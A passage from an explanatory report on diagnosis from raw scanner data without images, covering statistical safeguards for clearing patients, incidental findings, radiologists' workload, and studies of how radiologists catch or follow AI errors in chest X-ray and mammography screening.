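or zero if this is negative. With α at 10% and a prevalence of 22.8%, the minimum is 56%. At a prevalence of 0.5% there is no protection unless α is below 0.5%, and a minimum of 90% would require an α of 0.05%.

The group tested this on 123 people with lung cancer, using models that predicted death within two years. The models didn't read raw scan data, but the rule for clearing patients is the same. For one model, adjusting the scores to the new patients' death rate cut the share of patients sent for human review from 100% to 42.5%. Overall coverage, the usual measure, stayed at about 91% and didn't reveal that the system had cleared 39% of the patients who died.

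The remedy is to calibrate a separate threshold on diseased cases alone. This reduced the share of patients who died after being wrongly cleared to 1.7% of all deaths, but it sent 95.6% of patients for review because there were too few deaths to calibrate with. An error rate of 10% requires at least nine diseased cases, and the calibration samples averaged about seven. With fewer than nine, the system can never rule out the disease.

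The same formula gives a minimum of 99 diseased cases for an error rate of 1%. At a prevalence of 0.5%, a hospital would have to scan about 19,800 people to find that many. These results come from one small group of patients, split at random 200 times, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere, although the arithmetic does.

### Scanning until the answer settles

Wen and colleagues also used conformal prediction to decide when an MRI scan can stop. Their simulated scanner starts at an acceleration factor of 16, and a network generates 32 plausible images from the data. A classifier then estimates the probability of a torn meniscus from each image. If the 32 probabilities vary widely, the missing data could still change the answer. The method converts this variation into an interval that should have a 99% chance of containing the classifier's output for the complete image. If the interval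 is wider than 0.1, the scanner records more lines and the method computes a new interval.

On eight test knees, two versions of this method reached average accelerations of 5.2 and 6.8. A version that used the same interval width for every slice needed half of k-space each time, an acceleration of 2. *CUTE-MRI* (2025) also proposes using the width of a conformal interval to decide when to stop scanning, but the interval is for a numerical measurement.

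The interval covers the output the classifier would give for the complete image, and that output may be wrong. If the classifier would give a torn meniscus a probability of 0.05 even with all the data, a narrow interval around 0.05 satisfies the guarantee, and the patient goes home undiagnosed. The method measures only the uncertainty that comes from a short scan, so other checks are needed for the classifier's own errors. Wen and colleagues call their MRI application preliminary and not ready for clinical use.

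### An error estimate built into the network

The knee reconstruction network of Lyu and colleagues, introduced earlier, produces each image with a map of the likely error at every pixel and a risk score for the slice. The group first trained the reconstruction part and froze it, then trained the auditing part to predict the difference between each reconstruction and the image from complete data. The auditing part receives the reconstruction, the changes the network made to the rough picture, and the reconstruction's mismatch with the recorded k-space samples.

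On fastMRI knee scans, the risk scores ranked slices almost exactly by their true error. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, was 0.991 at an acceleration factor of 4, 0.956 at 8 and 0.960 at 12. At factors of 4 and 8, a hospital could have accepted the 80% of slices with the lowest risk scores, and fewer than 10% of them would have been failures. A simple rule based on how much the network had changed the rough picture wasn't useful for this.

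The risk scores predicted error much less well on Stanford's knee scans, which came from a different scanner and protocol, apparently even after the group had retrained the network on Stanford data. Of all slices, 20.1% had a high error. Among the half with the lowest risk scores, 13.4% did, so a third of the high-error slices had been scored as relatively safe. An error estimate learned from one kind of scan can fail on another, and Lyu and colleagues advise checking or recalibrating it for each new protocol.

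Researchers could build a similar check into an image-free network. They could remove lines from complete scans, compare the network's answers before and after, and train a second output to predict the change. Like the method of Wen and colleagues, this would estimate the distance from the complete-data answer, which may itself be wrong. Lyu and colleagues' scores are similarly limited because they predict errors in the image as a whole, and the group hasn't tested with radiologists whether slices with low scores are safe to diagnose from.

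### Unfamiliar scans and phantoms

Conformal guarantees and learned error estimates depend on familiar data, so a system also needs an alarm for unfamiliar data. The simplest kind compares each scan with a record of normal ones and could check the number of coils, the strength of each coil's signal, the noise level and, in CT, the starting angle of the tube. Each check needs a limit, and strict limits cause many false alarms. If ten independent checks each flag 1% of normal scans, together they flag almost 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

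Raw data also allow a quick test for movement. The scanner could record the same k-space line at the start and end of the scan. If the patient kept still, the two recordings would differ only by noise. To detect a sideways shift, the software would have to compare the phases as well as the magnitudes.

The network's own uncertainty may be another warning sign. *Improving Trustworthiness of AI Disease Severity Rating in Medical Imaging* (2022) describes a conformal system that graded narrowing of the spinal canal on MRI. Its uncertainty tended to be high for scans where a neuroradiologist noted tumours, metal implants or movement artefacts. Detecting tumours was not part of the system's task, so this is an encouraging sign that uncertainty could help flag diseases a network was not built to detect. But this was only a tendency, and a network can also give a low uncertainty for a scan unlike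 any in its training data.

No alarm can detect what the scanner didn't record. If a sparse scan skips the samples that a disease changes, the patient's data look normal.

Phantom scans test the machine between patients. A phantom here is a physical object with known contents, such as a container with measured amounts of fluid, unlike the digital brains in the multiple sclerosis study. Staff scan it on a schedule, run the network and compare the output with the known value and with outputs from earlier weeks. If the signal in the proposed hydrocephalus device were 20% too strong, the device would report 120 millilitres of fluid for a phantom containing 100.

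Phantoms are better for checking a system that outputs a measurement than one that answers a yes-or-no question. A haemorrhage classifier's answer for a phantom means little unless the phantom closely imitates a head. Staff can still compare the phantom's raw data from week to week to detect a weak coil or a drifting gradient. But a phantom doesn't move, breathe or have an unexpected implant, so a perfect series of phantom scans shows only that the scanner is stable.

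### Confirming alarms and finding misses

Doctors can check a positive result with a full scan. Suppose 60,000 people take a test with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and 0.5% of them are ill. The test detects 270 of the 300 ill people and gives 5,970 false positives. Checking every positive result takes 6,240 full scans and removes the false positives, but the 30 ill people the test missed don't get a full scan.

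Checking only the patients the network flags can also make the test look perfect. The hospital's records would list 270 confirmed cases, all flagged by the network, for an apparent sensitivity of 100%. The cases the network missed would not appear in the records because nobody checked the unflagged patients.

Which results need confirmation depends on what doctors do next. In the stroke triage that Lee and colleagues proposed, the dangerous error is missing a haemorrhage, because a haemorrhage rules out clot-dissolving drugs. Patients whom the network clears of haemorrhage therefore need a confirming scan before they receive the drugs.

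A hospital can look for diseases the network missed by following cleared patients through their medical records. A missed haemorrhage may become obvious within days, while a slow-growing tumour can take years. The hospital won't find misses in patients who move away, or diseases that never cause symptoms. It will also wrongly count some diseases that began after the scan as misses.

A random audit calls back some cleared patients for a full scan, which gives faster results. The choice has to be random because doctors would tend to pick people who already seem ill. In the example, the test cleared 53,760 people, including the 30 it missed.

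| Share audited | Extra full scans | Misses found on average | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,688 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 10% | 5,376 | 3 | 4% |
| 20% | 10,752 | 6 | 0.1% |

An audit of 5% would find no misses about one time in five, even though the test misses a tenth of all disease. The hospital could improve its chance of finding misses by auditing more of the people whose scores were close to the alarm threshold, as long as it corrects for the uneven sampling when it estimates the total.

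### How many patients a safety claim needs

Suppose a trial includes 300 diseased patients and the network misses none. If its true miss rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

The trial therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the miss rate is below about 1%. When a trial has no misses among n diseased patients, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/n. The next table shows how many people researchers would have to scan, on average, to find n diseased patients if the prevalence is 0.5%.

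| Diseased patients, none missed | Upper limit on the miss rate | People to scan |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 6,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 60,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 600,000 |

All 60,000 people in the middle row also need a reliable diagnosis from another source, such as a full scan or long follow-up. Otherwise, the researchers can't know whether they have found every case. Recruiting 300 people with a known diagnosis would be much cheaper, but their disease is often more advanced, and therefore easier to detect, than the disease a screening test has to find.

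Existing studies are much smaller than this. With 10% of k-space, the system in *Active Sampling for MRI-based Sequential Decision Making* missed about 16% of the sprained ligaments, but the test included only 107 slices with a sprain. Even if every slice had come from a different person, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate would run from about 10% to 24%.

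## What the radiologist does beyond answering one question

A trial can measure how often a network misses one disease, but a radiologist's report covers much more. Radiologists also help choose the scan, compare it with older ones, show surgeons where a tumour lies and take calls from other doctors. Some of these tasks depend on an image and others on a person, so removing the image would disrupt different tasks from removing the radiologist.

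### How radiologists spend their time

In autumn 2012, an observer followed 14 radiologists at three hospitals in the Vancouver area for about 154 hours, according to the trade site Diagnostic Imaging. *The Evolving Role of the Radiologist* reports that they spent 36.4% of their time interpreting images and 43.8% on other duties, such as deciding how staff should perform a requested scan.

Radiology Business' *Image interpretation vs. workflow interruption* describes a similar exercise with 13 radiologists at a children's hospital in Ohio. AuntMinnie, another trade site, reports that they spent 52% of their time interpreting images and 47% on interruptions. About half of their time away from reading went to in-person conversations, and the longest uninterrupted period was 20 minutes.

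Langlotz (2025), in *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, gets a much higher figure, 66.7%, by averaging the Vancouver study with a study of a trainee neuroradiologist. If he had used Vancouver's 36.4%, the trainee would have had to spend 97% of the day interpreting, so his category must be wider, and he says it includes procedures. He puts conversations with colleagues and patients at about 12% of working time and choosing scan protocols at 5.5%. All these studies were small and most of the data came from teaching hospitals, so the share for a typical radiologist could be anywhere in this range.

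Software that answers one question saves radiologists little reading. In his forecast of radiologists' hours, Langlotz assumes that detection software will save no time on CT and MRI, because the radiologist still has to read the whole scan and check the false alarms. He expects a 20% time saving from software that drafts the entire report. Both figures are largely his own judgement, since he found little published evidence.

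### Which tasks need an image or a person

| Task | Need for an image | Need for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and adjusting the scan | Earlier images help | For unusual requests |
| Rejecting a bad scan | Helpful, but software can check raw data | For doubtful cases |
| Comparing with earlier scans | Yes, unless both scans gave the same measurement | To judge what a change means |
| Weighing the patient's history | Only to interpret a particular spot | Partly, since software can use recorded facts |
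| Noticing incidental findings | Yes, unless a network looks for each one | For anything the software doesn't cover |
| Locating disease for treatment | Yes, in practice | Yes |
| Discussing the case | Yes, beyond the bare answer | Yes |
| Answering for the report | No, but it allows a check | A person or an organisation |

Choosing the scan is a good candidate for automation. Langlotz cites software that could select the protocol for 69% of examinations with 95% accuracy. But the choice matters more when the scan is designed around a closed question, because whoever picks the question also decides what the scanner records. An ordinary head scan may still show a disease it wasn't ordered to look for.

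Comparison with earlier scans can work without an image if both scans measured the same thing. Suppose a scan without gradients estimates 1 millilitre of multiple sclerosis lesions this year and the same next year. The equal totals could mean that the disease was stable, or that an old lesion shrank while a new one appeared. Two images would show which happened.

The patient's history changes what a result means. With the hypothetical test used earlier, only 8% of alarms are true if one patient in 100 is ill, but 69% are true if the history raises the chance of disease to 20% before the scan. A program can do this calculation without an image. But a radiologist also uses the history to interpret the image, for instance by taking a small spot in the brain more seriously in someone who has had melanoma.

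Surgeons, radiotherapists and doctors who take biopsies need to know exactly where the disease is. Networks such as DiSK can outline it without producing an image for anyone to view, but a surgeon also has to see what lies between the skin and the tumour. A patient with a positive image-free result would therefore need an ordinary scan before surgery, radiotherapy or a biopsy.

Radiologists spend a good deal of time discussing cases, especially at night. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists face constant interruptions during daily work* reports an average of 72 phone calls in a 12-hour shift, lasting 108 minutes in total. A surgeon who calls to ask whether a tumour touches an artery needs someone who can look at the image. Without an image, the radiologist could only repeat the network's answer and discuss what to do next.

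A doctor, a hospital or a manufacturer also has to take responsibility for a report that proves wrong. Taking responsibility doesn't strictly require an image, but a radiologist who signs a report without one is vouching for a result they can't check by looking.

### Incidental findings

An incidental finding is an abnormality that appears on a scan ordered for another reason. *Prevalence and outcomes of incidental imaging findings* (2018) pooled 20 systematic reviews covering 240 studies. The table gives the rates it found, some as listed by NEJM Journal Watch. The emergency CT figure comes from *Incidental Radiology Findings on Computed Tomography Studies in Emergency Department Patients* (2022), a meta-analysis by Evans, Arthur and colleagues.

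| Scan | Share with an incidental finding |
|---|---|
| Chest CT | 45% |
| CT colonography, a scan of the bowel | 38% |
| Heart MRI | 34% |
| CT in emergency departments | 31% |
| Brain MRI | 22% |
| Spine MRI | 22% |

Most of these findings are harmless. Gibson, Paul and colleagues (2018), in *Potentially serious incidental findings on brain and body magnetic resonance imaging*, counted only those that might threaten life or seriously affect health. Among people without symptoms, the rate was 1.4% for brain MRI and 3.9% for MRI of the brain and body, although the second figure has a 95% confidence interval of 0.4% to 27.1%.

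Five of their studies together followed up 234 people, of whom 48, or about a fifth, had a serious diagnosis. Another 117 still had no clear diagnosis, nearly all of them from one study in which doctors often chose to wait and see. Among those with a clear diagnosis, 41% had a serious one, so the true share may be higher than a fifth.

The chance that an incidental finding is cancer depends heavily on the organ. In the 2018 review of reviews, fewer than 5% of incidental findings in the brain and adrenal glands were malignant, compared with about a quarter in the kidney, thyroid and ovary, and 42% in the breast.

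Gibson, Littlejohns and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of detecting potentially serious incidental findings during multi-modal imaging*, tested how much the detection of such findings depends on who looks at the scans. They used MRI and bone-density scans of the first 1,000 people in UK Biobank's imaging study, whose average age was 62. In one procedure, the radiographers who operated the scanners flagged anything worrying they happened to notice, and a radiologist then checked it. In the other, radiologists reviewed every scan.

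| People per 1,000 | Radiographers flag | Radiologists review every scan |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially serious finding | 18 | 179 |
| Serious final diagnosis | 5 | 21 |
| No serious diagnosis confirmed | 13 | 158 |

The radiographers had no training in interpreting images, and they missed 16 of the 21 serious diagnoses. They were able to notice the other five because there was a picture on the screen. An image-free scan could have found only those of the 21 that it was set up to detect.

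Emergency departments offer a similar comparison in people who are ill. *Incidental Malignancies in the Emergency Department* (Takayasu, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2026) describes 25 incidental cancers found in 15,347 CT reports from a Japanese hospital. The emergency doctors recognised 16 at the first visit. The other nine were identified from the reports of radiologists, who read every scan by the next working day or soon after.

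The group then mixed the nine missed cases with nine cases without cancer and gave them to ten emergency doctors to review in quiet conditions. Each doctor found two to four of the nine cancers, and all ten missed the same three. Distraction alone therefore doesn't explain the misses. The test was unusually hard because colleagues had already missed every cancer in it. No radiologists took the test for comparison.

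Radiologists also miss incidental findings or leave them out of the report. *An Adrenal Incidentaloma* describes a second reading of 356 CT scans that found adrenal masses in 42 patients. The original reports had mentioned only 25.

### When seeing less is better

Noticing more can also do harm. In UK Biobank, full review by radiologists found 16 more serious diagnoses than flagging did, but it also sent 145 more people to their doctors over something that wasn't confirmed as serious, about nine for every extra diagnosis. Twelve people without a serious diagnosis had invasive procedures, and about one in six of all those who received a warning said it had affected their emotional wellbeing.

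About one in five warnings from heart or brain MRI led to a serious diagnosis, compared with 3 of 68 from body MRI. Even a serious diagnosis doesn't always help the patient, because treating some conditions early brings no benefit or does harm. UK Biobank concluded that flagging was the more justifiable policy for its volunteers.

*Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey* (Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues, 2019) asked 376 American doctors about the tests and treatments that follow an incidental finding. Nearly 87% said that such a chain of care had harmed a patient of theirs, most often through worry, the burden of treatment or cost. At least once a month, about 31% saw a chain that led to nothing important and 15% saw a useful one. Fear of a lawsuit was a reason 31% gave for pursuing their most recent finding. The survey relied on memory and counted doctors rather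 than patients, so it can't show what share of patients come to harm.

In *Incidentalomas*, Chojniak (2015) calls most incidental findings a form of overdiagnosis, the detection of disease that would never have caused symptoms or death. A healthy person may therefore be better off if a scan is used only to answer the question it was ordered for.

However, a hospital can limit what it looks for and still make the image. *The UK Biobank imaging enhancement of 100,000 participants* explains that volunteers agree in advance that nobody will routinely check their scans for disease. The images remain available if a radiographer notices something or a question arises later.

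### A tumour on a scan for haemorrhage

The case for seeing less is weaker when the patient is ill, because a disease the scan wasn't ordered to check for may be causing the symptoms. Suppose a woman suddenly has trouble speaking. Her doctor suspects a stroke and orders a head scan to rule out haemorrhage before giving a clot-dissolving drug. She has no haemorrhage, but she does have a brain tumour.

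*Magnetic resonance imaging of arterial stroke mimics* describes a real patient with similar symptoms, a 54-year-old woman with a glioblastoma. It warns that giving such a patient the drug risks causing a haemorrhage and delays the right treatment. *A central nervous system metastasis of melanoma with stroke‐like onset* reports that 20% to 25% of suspected strokes in the UK are other conditions, and that 5% to 8% of those conditions are brain tumours. That would make one or two of every 100 suspected strokes a brain tumour.

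A network that outputs "no haemorrhage" is correct, so what happens to the woman depends on who else is involved and what they can see.

In ordinary practice, a radiologist checks for haemorrhage and looks at the rest of the brain. If the tumour is visible, the radiologist calls the emergency doctor, who withholds the drug and orders a more detailed scan. *Telestroke Assessment With Perfusion CT Improves the Diagnostic Accuracy* describes an Australian telestroke service that often skipped its advanced CT scan because the plain one had already shown an established stroke, a bleed or a tumour. But a plain CT can miss a tumour, as it did the meningioma in *Pitfalls in Neuroimaging of Headache*, so the woman's safety isn't guaranteed.

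If a machine trained only on haemorrhage reads the image without a radiologist, its report will not include the tumour. The emergency doctor might open the image and notice it, but Takayasu and colleagues' results show how easily the doctor could miss it. A machine also trained on tumours might report it, so training machines to look for more conditions would prevent some of these omissions.

A radiologist without an image has only the patient's history for clues. Brain metastases typically cause symptoms for about two weeks before diagnosis, so earlier headaches or weakness could prompt the radiologist to request an ordinary scan. But 5% to 10% of brain tumours start as suddenly as a stroke, and in those cases the history may give no warning. In the stroke triage that Lee and colleagues proposed, a full-dose CT follows if the network finds no haemorrhage. That second scan could reveal the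 tumour if someone reads it for more than haemorrhage.

Without an image or a radiologist, the all-clear goes straight to the emergency doctor. If the doctor takes it as clearance to treat a stroke, the woman gets the drug. Otherwise, the tumour may go undetected until her symptoms lead to another scan. She would be better off if the network mistook the tumour for blood, because the false alarm would stop the drug and lead to a full scan.

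### What a stored image allows later

If a machine reads the woman's scan without a radiologist and misses the tumour, the image showing it is still in the archive. A specialist could open that image the next day for a second opinion and correct the mistake, much as the Japanese radiologists did with the nine missed cancers. A second opinion on a diagnosis made without an image would have to come from another network or a new scan.

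A radiologist can also use an old image to answer a question that nobody had when it was taken. If a chest scan shows a nodule, the radiologist can look for it on a scan from five years earlier, even if that scan was for something else. A nodule that hasn't grown in five years is much less worrying than a new one.

New software can also reread old images. Discover's *Taking A Closer Look at AI and Disease Diagnostics* (2022) describes a mammogram that would have looked normal to a radiologist. Mirai, a network from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rated the patient high-risk, and she developed breast cancer four years after the mammogram.

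In court, a stored image lets independent experts judge whether a lesion was visible at the time, although knowing the outcome makes it easier to spot. With an image-free system, experts could rerun the network on saved raw data, but this would only show whether it gives the same answer. An image can't settle every dispute, however. Relias Media's *Incidental Findings for ED Patients Are Common, Staff Do Not Always Act* describes cases in which a patient never returned for a follow-up scan and later developed lung cancer. These cases usually depend on whether the court believes the doctor or the patient about what was said, so a written record of the conversation also matters.

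Trainee radiologists and neural networks also learn from archived images. Trainees study past cases whose outcome is known, and Mirai's developers used more than 200,000 mammograms. Most image-free networks depend on archives too, for their simulated raw data and often for their labels. If hospitals stored only answers, developers would have no archived images for training a network to detect a disease that nobody had asked about.

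Saving complete raw data would preserve most of these uses, since software could reconstruct the image later, though the files would be much larger. Software could reconstruct only a poorer image from a sparse scan, and no image from a scan without gradients.

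## How well radiologists catch a machine's errors

An image lets a radiologist overrule a machine, but the patient benefits only if the radiologist notices that the machine is wrong. Researchers have tested how well radiologists do this in experiments that gave them wrong suggestions, and in screening programmes where they worked with AI. In both settings, the AI read images that the radiologists could also see. None of the image-free studies in the earlier sections tested how doctors respond when the network gives a wrong answer.

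### Deliberately wrong suggestions

Automation bias is the tendency of people to follow a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays). The radiologists rated each mammogram on the BI-RADS scale, where 1 and 2 mean benign, 3 is uncertain, and 4 and 5 suggest cancer. Each mammogram came with a rating they believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

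| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to Inside Precision Medicine, yet they misjudged over half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion from the AI. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment* reports that the inexperienced readers gave the AI's accuracy a median score of nine out of ten and their own rating skills a two.

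These percentages don't carry over directly to a hospital. The AI system was simulated, and it was wrong in 12 of the 40 later cases (30%). Readers who see errors that often have many chances to become suspicious, so rarer errors might be harder to catch. The table also compares different mammograms. If the 12 with wrong suggestions were harder to judge, that difficulty would explain part of the drop.

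*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* avoids the second problem, because nine readers assessed the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery, and the AI sometimes marked a harmless variation in the arteries as one. On scans with these false alarms, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

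Experience therefore protected readers completely in one experiment and partially in the other. The aneurysm figures come from only 30 readings per group. They concern false alarms, so they don't show whether an experienced reader would find an aneurysm that the AI had missed.

### Accurate predictions that didn't help

An AI's wrong suggestions do harm, but a good AI should make up for this by being right most of the time. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), a working paper first issued in 2023, tested whether it does. In the experiment, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 Stanford patients, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's history. The AI used only the X-ray and gave a probability for each abnormality. The standard for a correct answer was the average judgement of five experienced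 chest radiologists.

The AI had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The best possible statistical combination of human and AI reached 0.88, so working together could have improved on the AI alone. Yet seeing the AI's predictions didn't improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, while seeing the patient's history reduced their error by 4%.

When the readers could see the AI's predictions, the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%. They became more accurate when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent but less accurate when it was uncertain, so their overall accuracy did not change.

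Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how a reader combines two pieces of evidence. If p is a probability, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the model is

log(odds with AI) = b · log(LR) + d · log(odds without AI)

LR, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more often the AI gives such a prediction for diseased patients than for healthy ones. An ideal reader would have b and d equal to 1 and count only what the AI adds to their own knowledge. The group estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, so readers gave the AI far too little weight compared with their own opinion, which the group calls automation neglect.

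The second mistake is that the readers treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, even though the radiologist and the AI look at the same X-ray and often base their judgments on the same shadow. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's prediction has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the AI has detected something new, the odds should rise to 1 to 1, or 50%, but with the estimated weights the reader only goes up to about 30%. If the AI's prediction is based on the shadow that the radiologist already took into account, the estimate should stay at 20%, but the reader still goes up to about 30%.

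The group used the model to sort the readers' assessments by how the AI's prediction should have changed them. The last column shows the error, which is the gap between the reader's probability and the experts' verdict. The average error across the experiment was 0.22.

| Expected response to the AI's prediction | Share of assessments | Change in error |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
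| Right direction, possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Weighted by their shares, the three changes add up to +0.002, or practically nothing.

Automation neglect is compatible with the mammography experiment, where readers trusted the AI too much. A reader can give the AI too little weight overall and still be misled in particular cases, because even a small shift towards a wrong prediction does harm. The experiments also presented the AI differently. Dratsch and colleagues showed readers a definite category from a system that had just been right ten times in a row, whereas the chest X-ray readers saw a probability, after studying 50 examples of the AI's output.

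According to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*, Dratsch suggests showing users how confident the system is as a remedy. But the chest X-ray readers had this information for every prediction, and the uncertain predictions still made them less accurate.

The experiment is limited by its 2019 AI and by its use of expert opinion as the standard, since most chest abnormalities have no definitive test. But *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis of studies on three-dimensional mammography, also found no significant improvement from AI assistance in either junior or senior radiologists.

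### Which readers benefit

An average effect of zero can hide some readers who improve and others who get worse. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked for such differences in 140 of the radiologists from the chest X-ray experiment, across 15 types of finding. On an error scale of 0 to 100, AI's effect ranged from raising one reader's error by 1.3 points to lowering another's by 1.4. Without AI, the readers' errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points, but the middle half were within about 2 points of each other. The researchers therefore conclude that AI could substantially change both a reader's accuracy and how that reader compares with colleagues.

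Yu and colleagues found that years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools all failed to predict which radiologists would benefit from AI assistance. This is consistent with the finding that experience protects against wrong suggestions, because they measured the overall effect of an AI that was usually right. An experienced reader might resist bad advice better but also make less use of good advice.

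Weaker readers didn't reliably benefit more from AI either. When the group measured skill and benefit on separate cases, it found no significant link between them. Weaker readers seemed to gain much more when the group measured both on the same cases, but a reader who does badly on a set of cases has partly been unlucky, and will tend to do better on a second reading of them whatever the AI contributes. Readers who judge their own accuracy more realistically do seem to gain more from AI, according to a 2026 analysis by Daniel Martin that Agarwal and colleagues cite.

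The size of the AI's error mattered most. Predictions within 20 points of the experts' estimate reduced the readers' error by 0.7 points on average, while predictions more than 80 points off increased it by 16.8. Only 371 readings involved errors that large, compared with 176,130 in the most accurate group.

Estimates that were too high did more harm than estimates that were equally far too low, and moderate underestimates were associated with better readings. This may be because most findings are absent in most patients, so a low estimate often moves a reader toward the correct answer. Yu and colleagues warn against inferring a psychological mechanism from this pattern, but the evidence of harm is stronger for false alarms than for missed disease.

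### MASAI: fewer readings, similar misses

In these experiments, radiologists read old cases, so their answers did not affect any patient's care. People and AI together have done well in screening programmes, where patients' care depends on the reading.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results of MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. With AI, the software first gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The radiologists could see the areas the software had marked as suspicious while they read.

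The main measure was interval cancers, which are found after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They include the cancers that everyone involved missed.

| Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

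Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced fewer missed cancers, but that reduction is uncertain. The rate of interval cancers with AI support was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could range from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI support was at most 20% worse, and it did so by a small margin, with 44% less reading work.

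The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it overstates how much AI reduced the number of missed cancers. Based on the figures, screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76, but the number of interval cancers fell by only 11. All the extra detections raise sensitivity, even though some of those cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening and some might never have caused harm.

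MASAI compared two complete ways of running a screening programme, so it can't show how often the radiologists corrected the AI. If the AI is seldom wrong, the overall result can be good even when the radiologists have considerable automation bias.

### PRAIM: who corrects whom

The German PRAIM study gives a closer view of the corrections. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites, where two radiologists read each mammogram. The software had two roles:

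- **Normal tag.** It labelled the least suspicious mammograms, 56.7% of the total, as "normal" in the work list, before the radiologist opened them.
- **Safety net.** For the most suspicious 1.5%, it said nothing until the radiologist had judged the mammogram unsuspicious. It then showed an alert, marked the area and asked the radiologist to reconsider.

Radiologists see the normal tag before they make a decision, while the safety net shows them the AI's result only afterward. In 59% of the examinations in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists could see either feature. The other used ordinary software and didn't know the AI's result.

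After statistical adjustment, the programme found more cancers with AI (6.7 per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it) and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that is confined to the milk ducts and doesn't always progress, so some of the gain may be overdiagnosis.

In the AI group, the safety net appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of these cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses that Eisemann and colleagues say would otherwise have been missed. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal, about a tenth as many as were found through the safety net. The programme's success is therefore mostly evidence that AI can catch human errors, rather than evidence of how well radiologists catch the AI's.

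The software computed the normal tag for the control group but did not show it, so the data also allow a rough test of whether seeing the tag made readers less alert.

| Mammograms the AI rated normal | Tag available to at least one reader | Tag hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

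At the control group's rate, readers in the AI group would have found about 36 cancers, 16 more than they did. That shortfall would be consistent with automation bias, but readers who saw the tag recalled women at least as often as the control group, which doesn't fit the idea that they passed these mammograms with little scrutiny. The counts are small and unadjusted, and the radiologists chose when to use the AI software. Some used it mainly for mammograms tagged as normal and used their old software for the rest.

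That freedom of choice is the study's main weakness. The researchers corrected for it statistically, but MASAI's random assignment is more reliable. The authors' affiliations include Vara, the company that makes the software. PRAIM had no results yet on interval cancers, so nobody knows how many cancers the readers missed by accepting normal tags or by rejecting 1,156 alerts.

### Skill after years of use

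None of these studies measured whether radiologists lose skill when they work with AI for years. The chest X-ray experiment randomised the order of its conditions, so Yu and colleagues could not track how readers changed over time. PRAIM collected its data while radiologists were still getting used to the software. To measure skill loss, researchers would have to test the same radiologists without AI before and after a long period of using it.

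PRAIM's radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those without a tag or an alert. The tagged ones may have been easier, but readers who hurry through more than half of their work get less practice at spotting the rare cancer in an ordinary-looking scan, which could plausibly weaken their skill. With image-free diagnosis they would get no such practice, because nobody would read the scans of patients whom the network had cleared. They would still have to interpret the full scans that follow an alarm.

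### Five missed cancers

A radiologist may catch more of a machine's errors by reading the scans without knowing its answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a machine reads the scans of 100 people with cancer and misses five. A radiologist who hasn't seen its answers would find 60% of the missed cancers, or three. One who has already seen that the machine called those scans normal would find 20%, or one.

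| Who checks the machine's all-clears | Missed cancers caught | Cancers still missed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 5 |
| A radiologist who has seen "normal" | 1 | 4 |
| A radiologist who looks independently | 3 | 2 |

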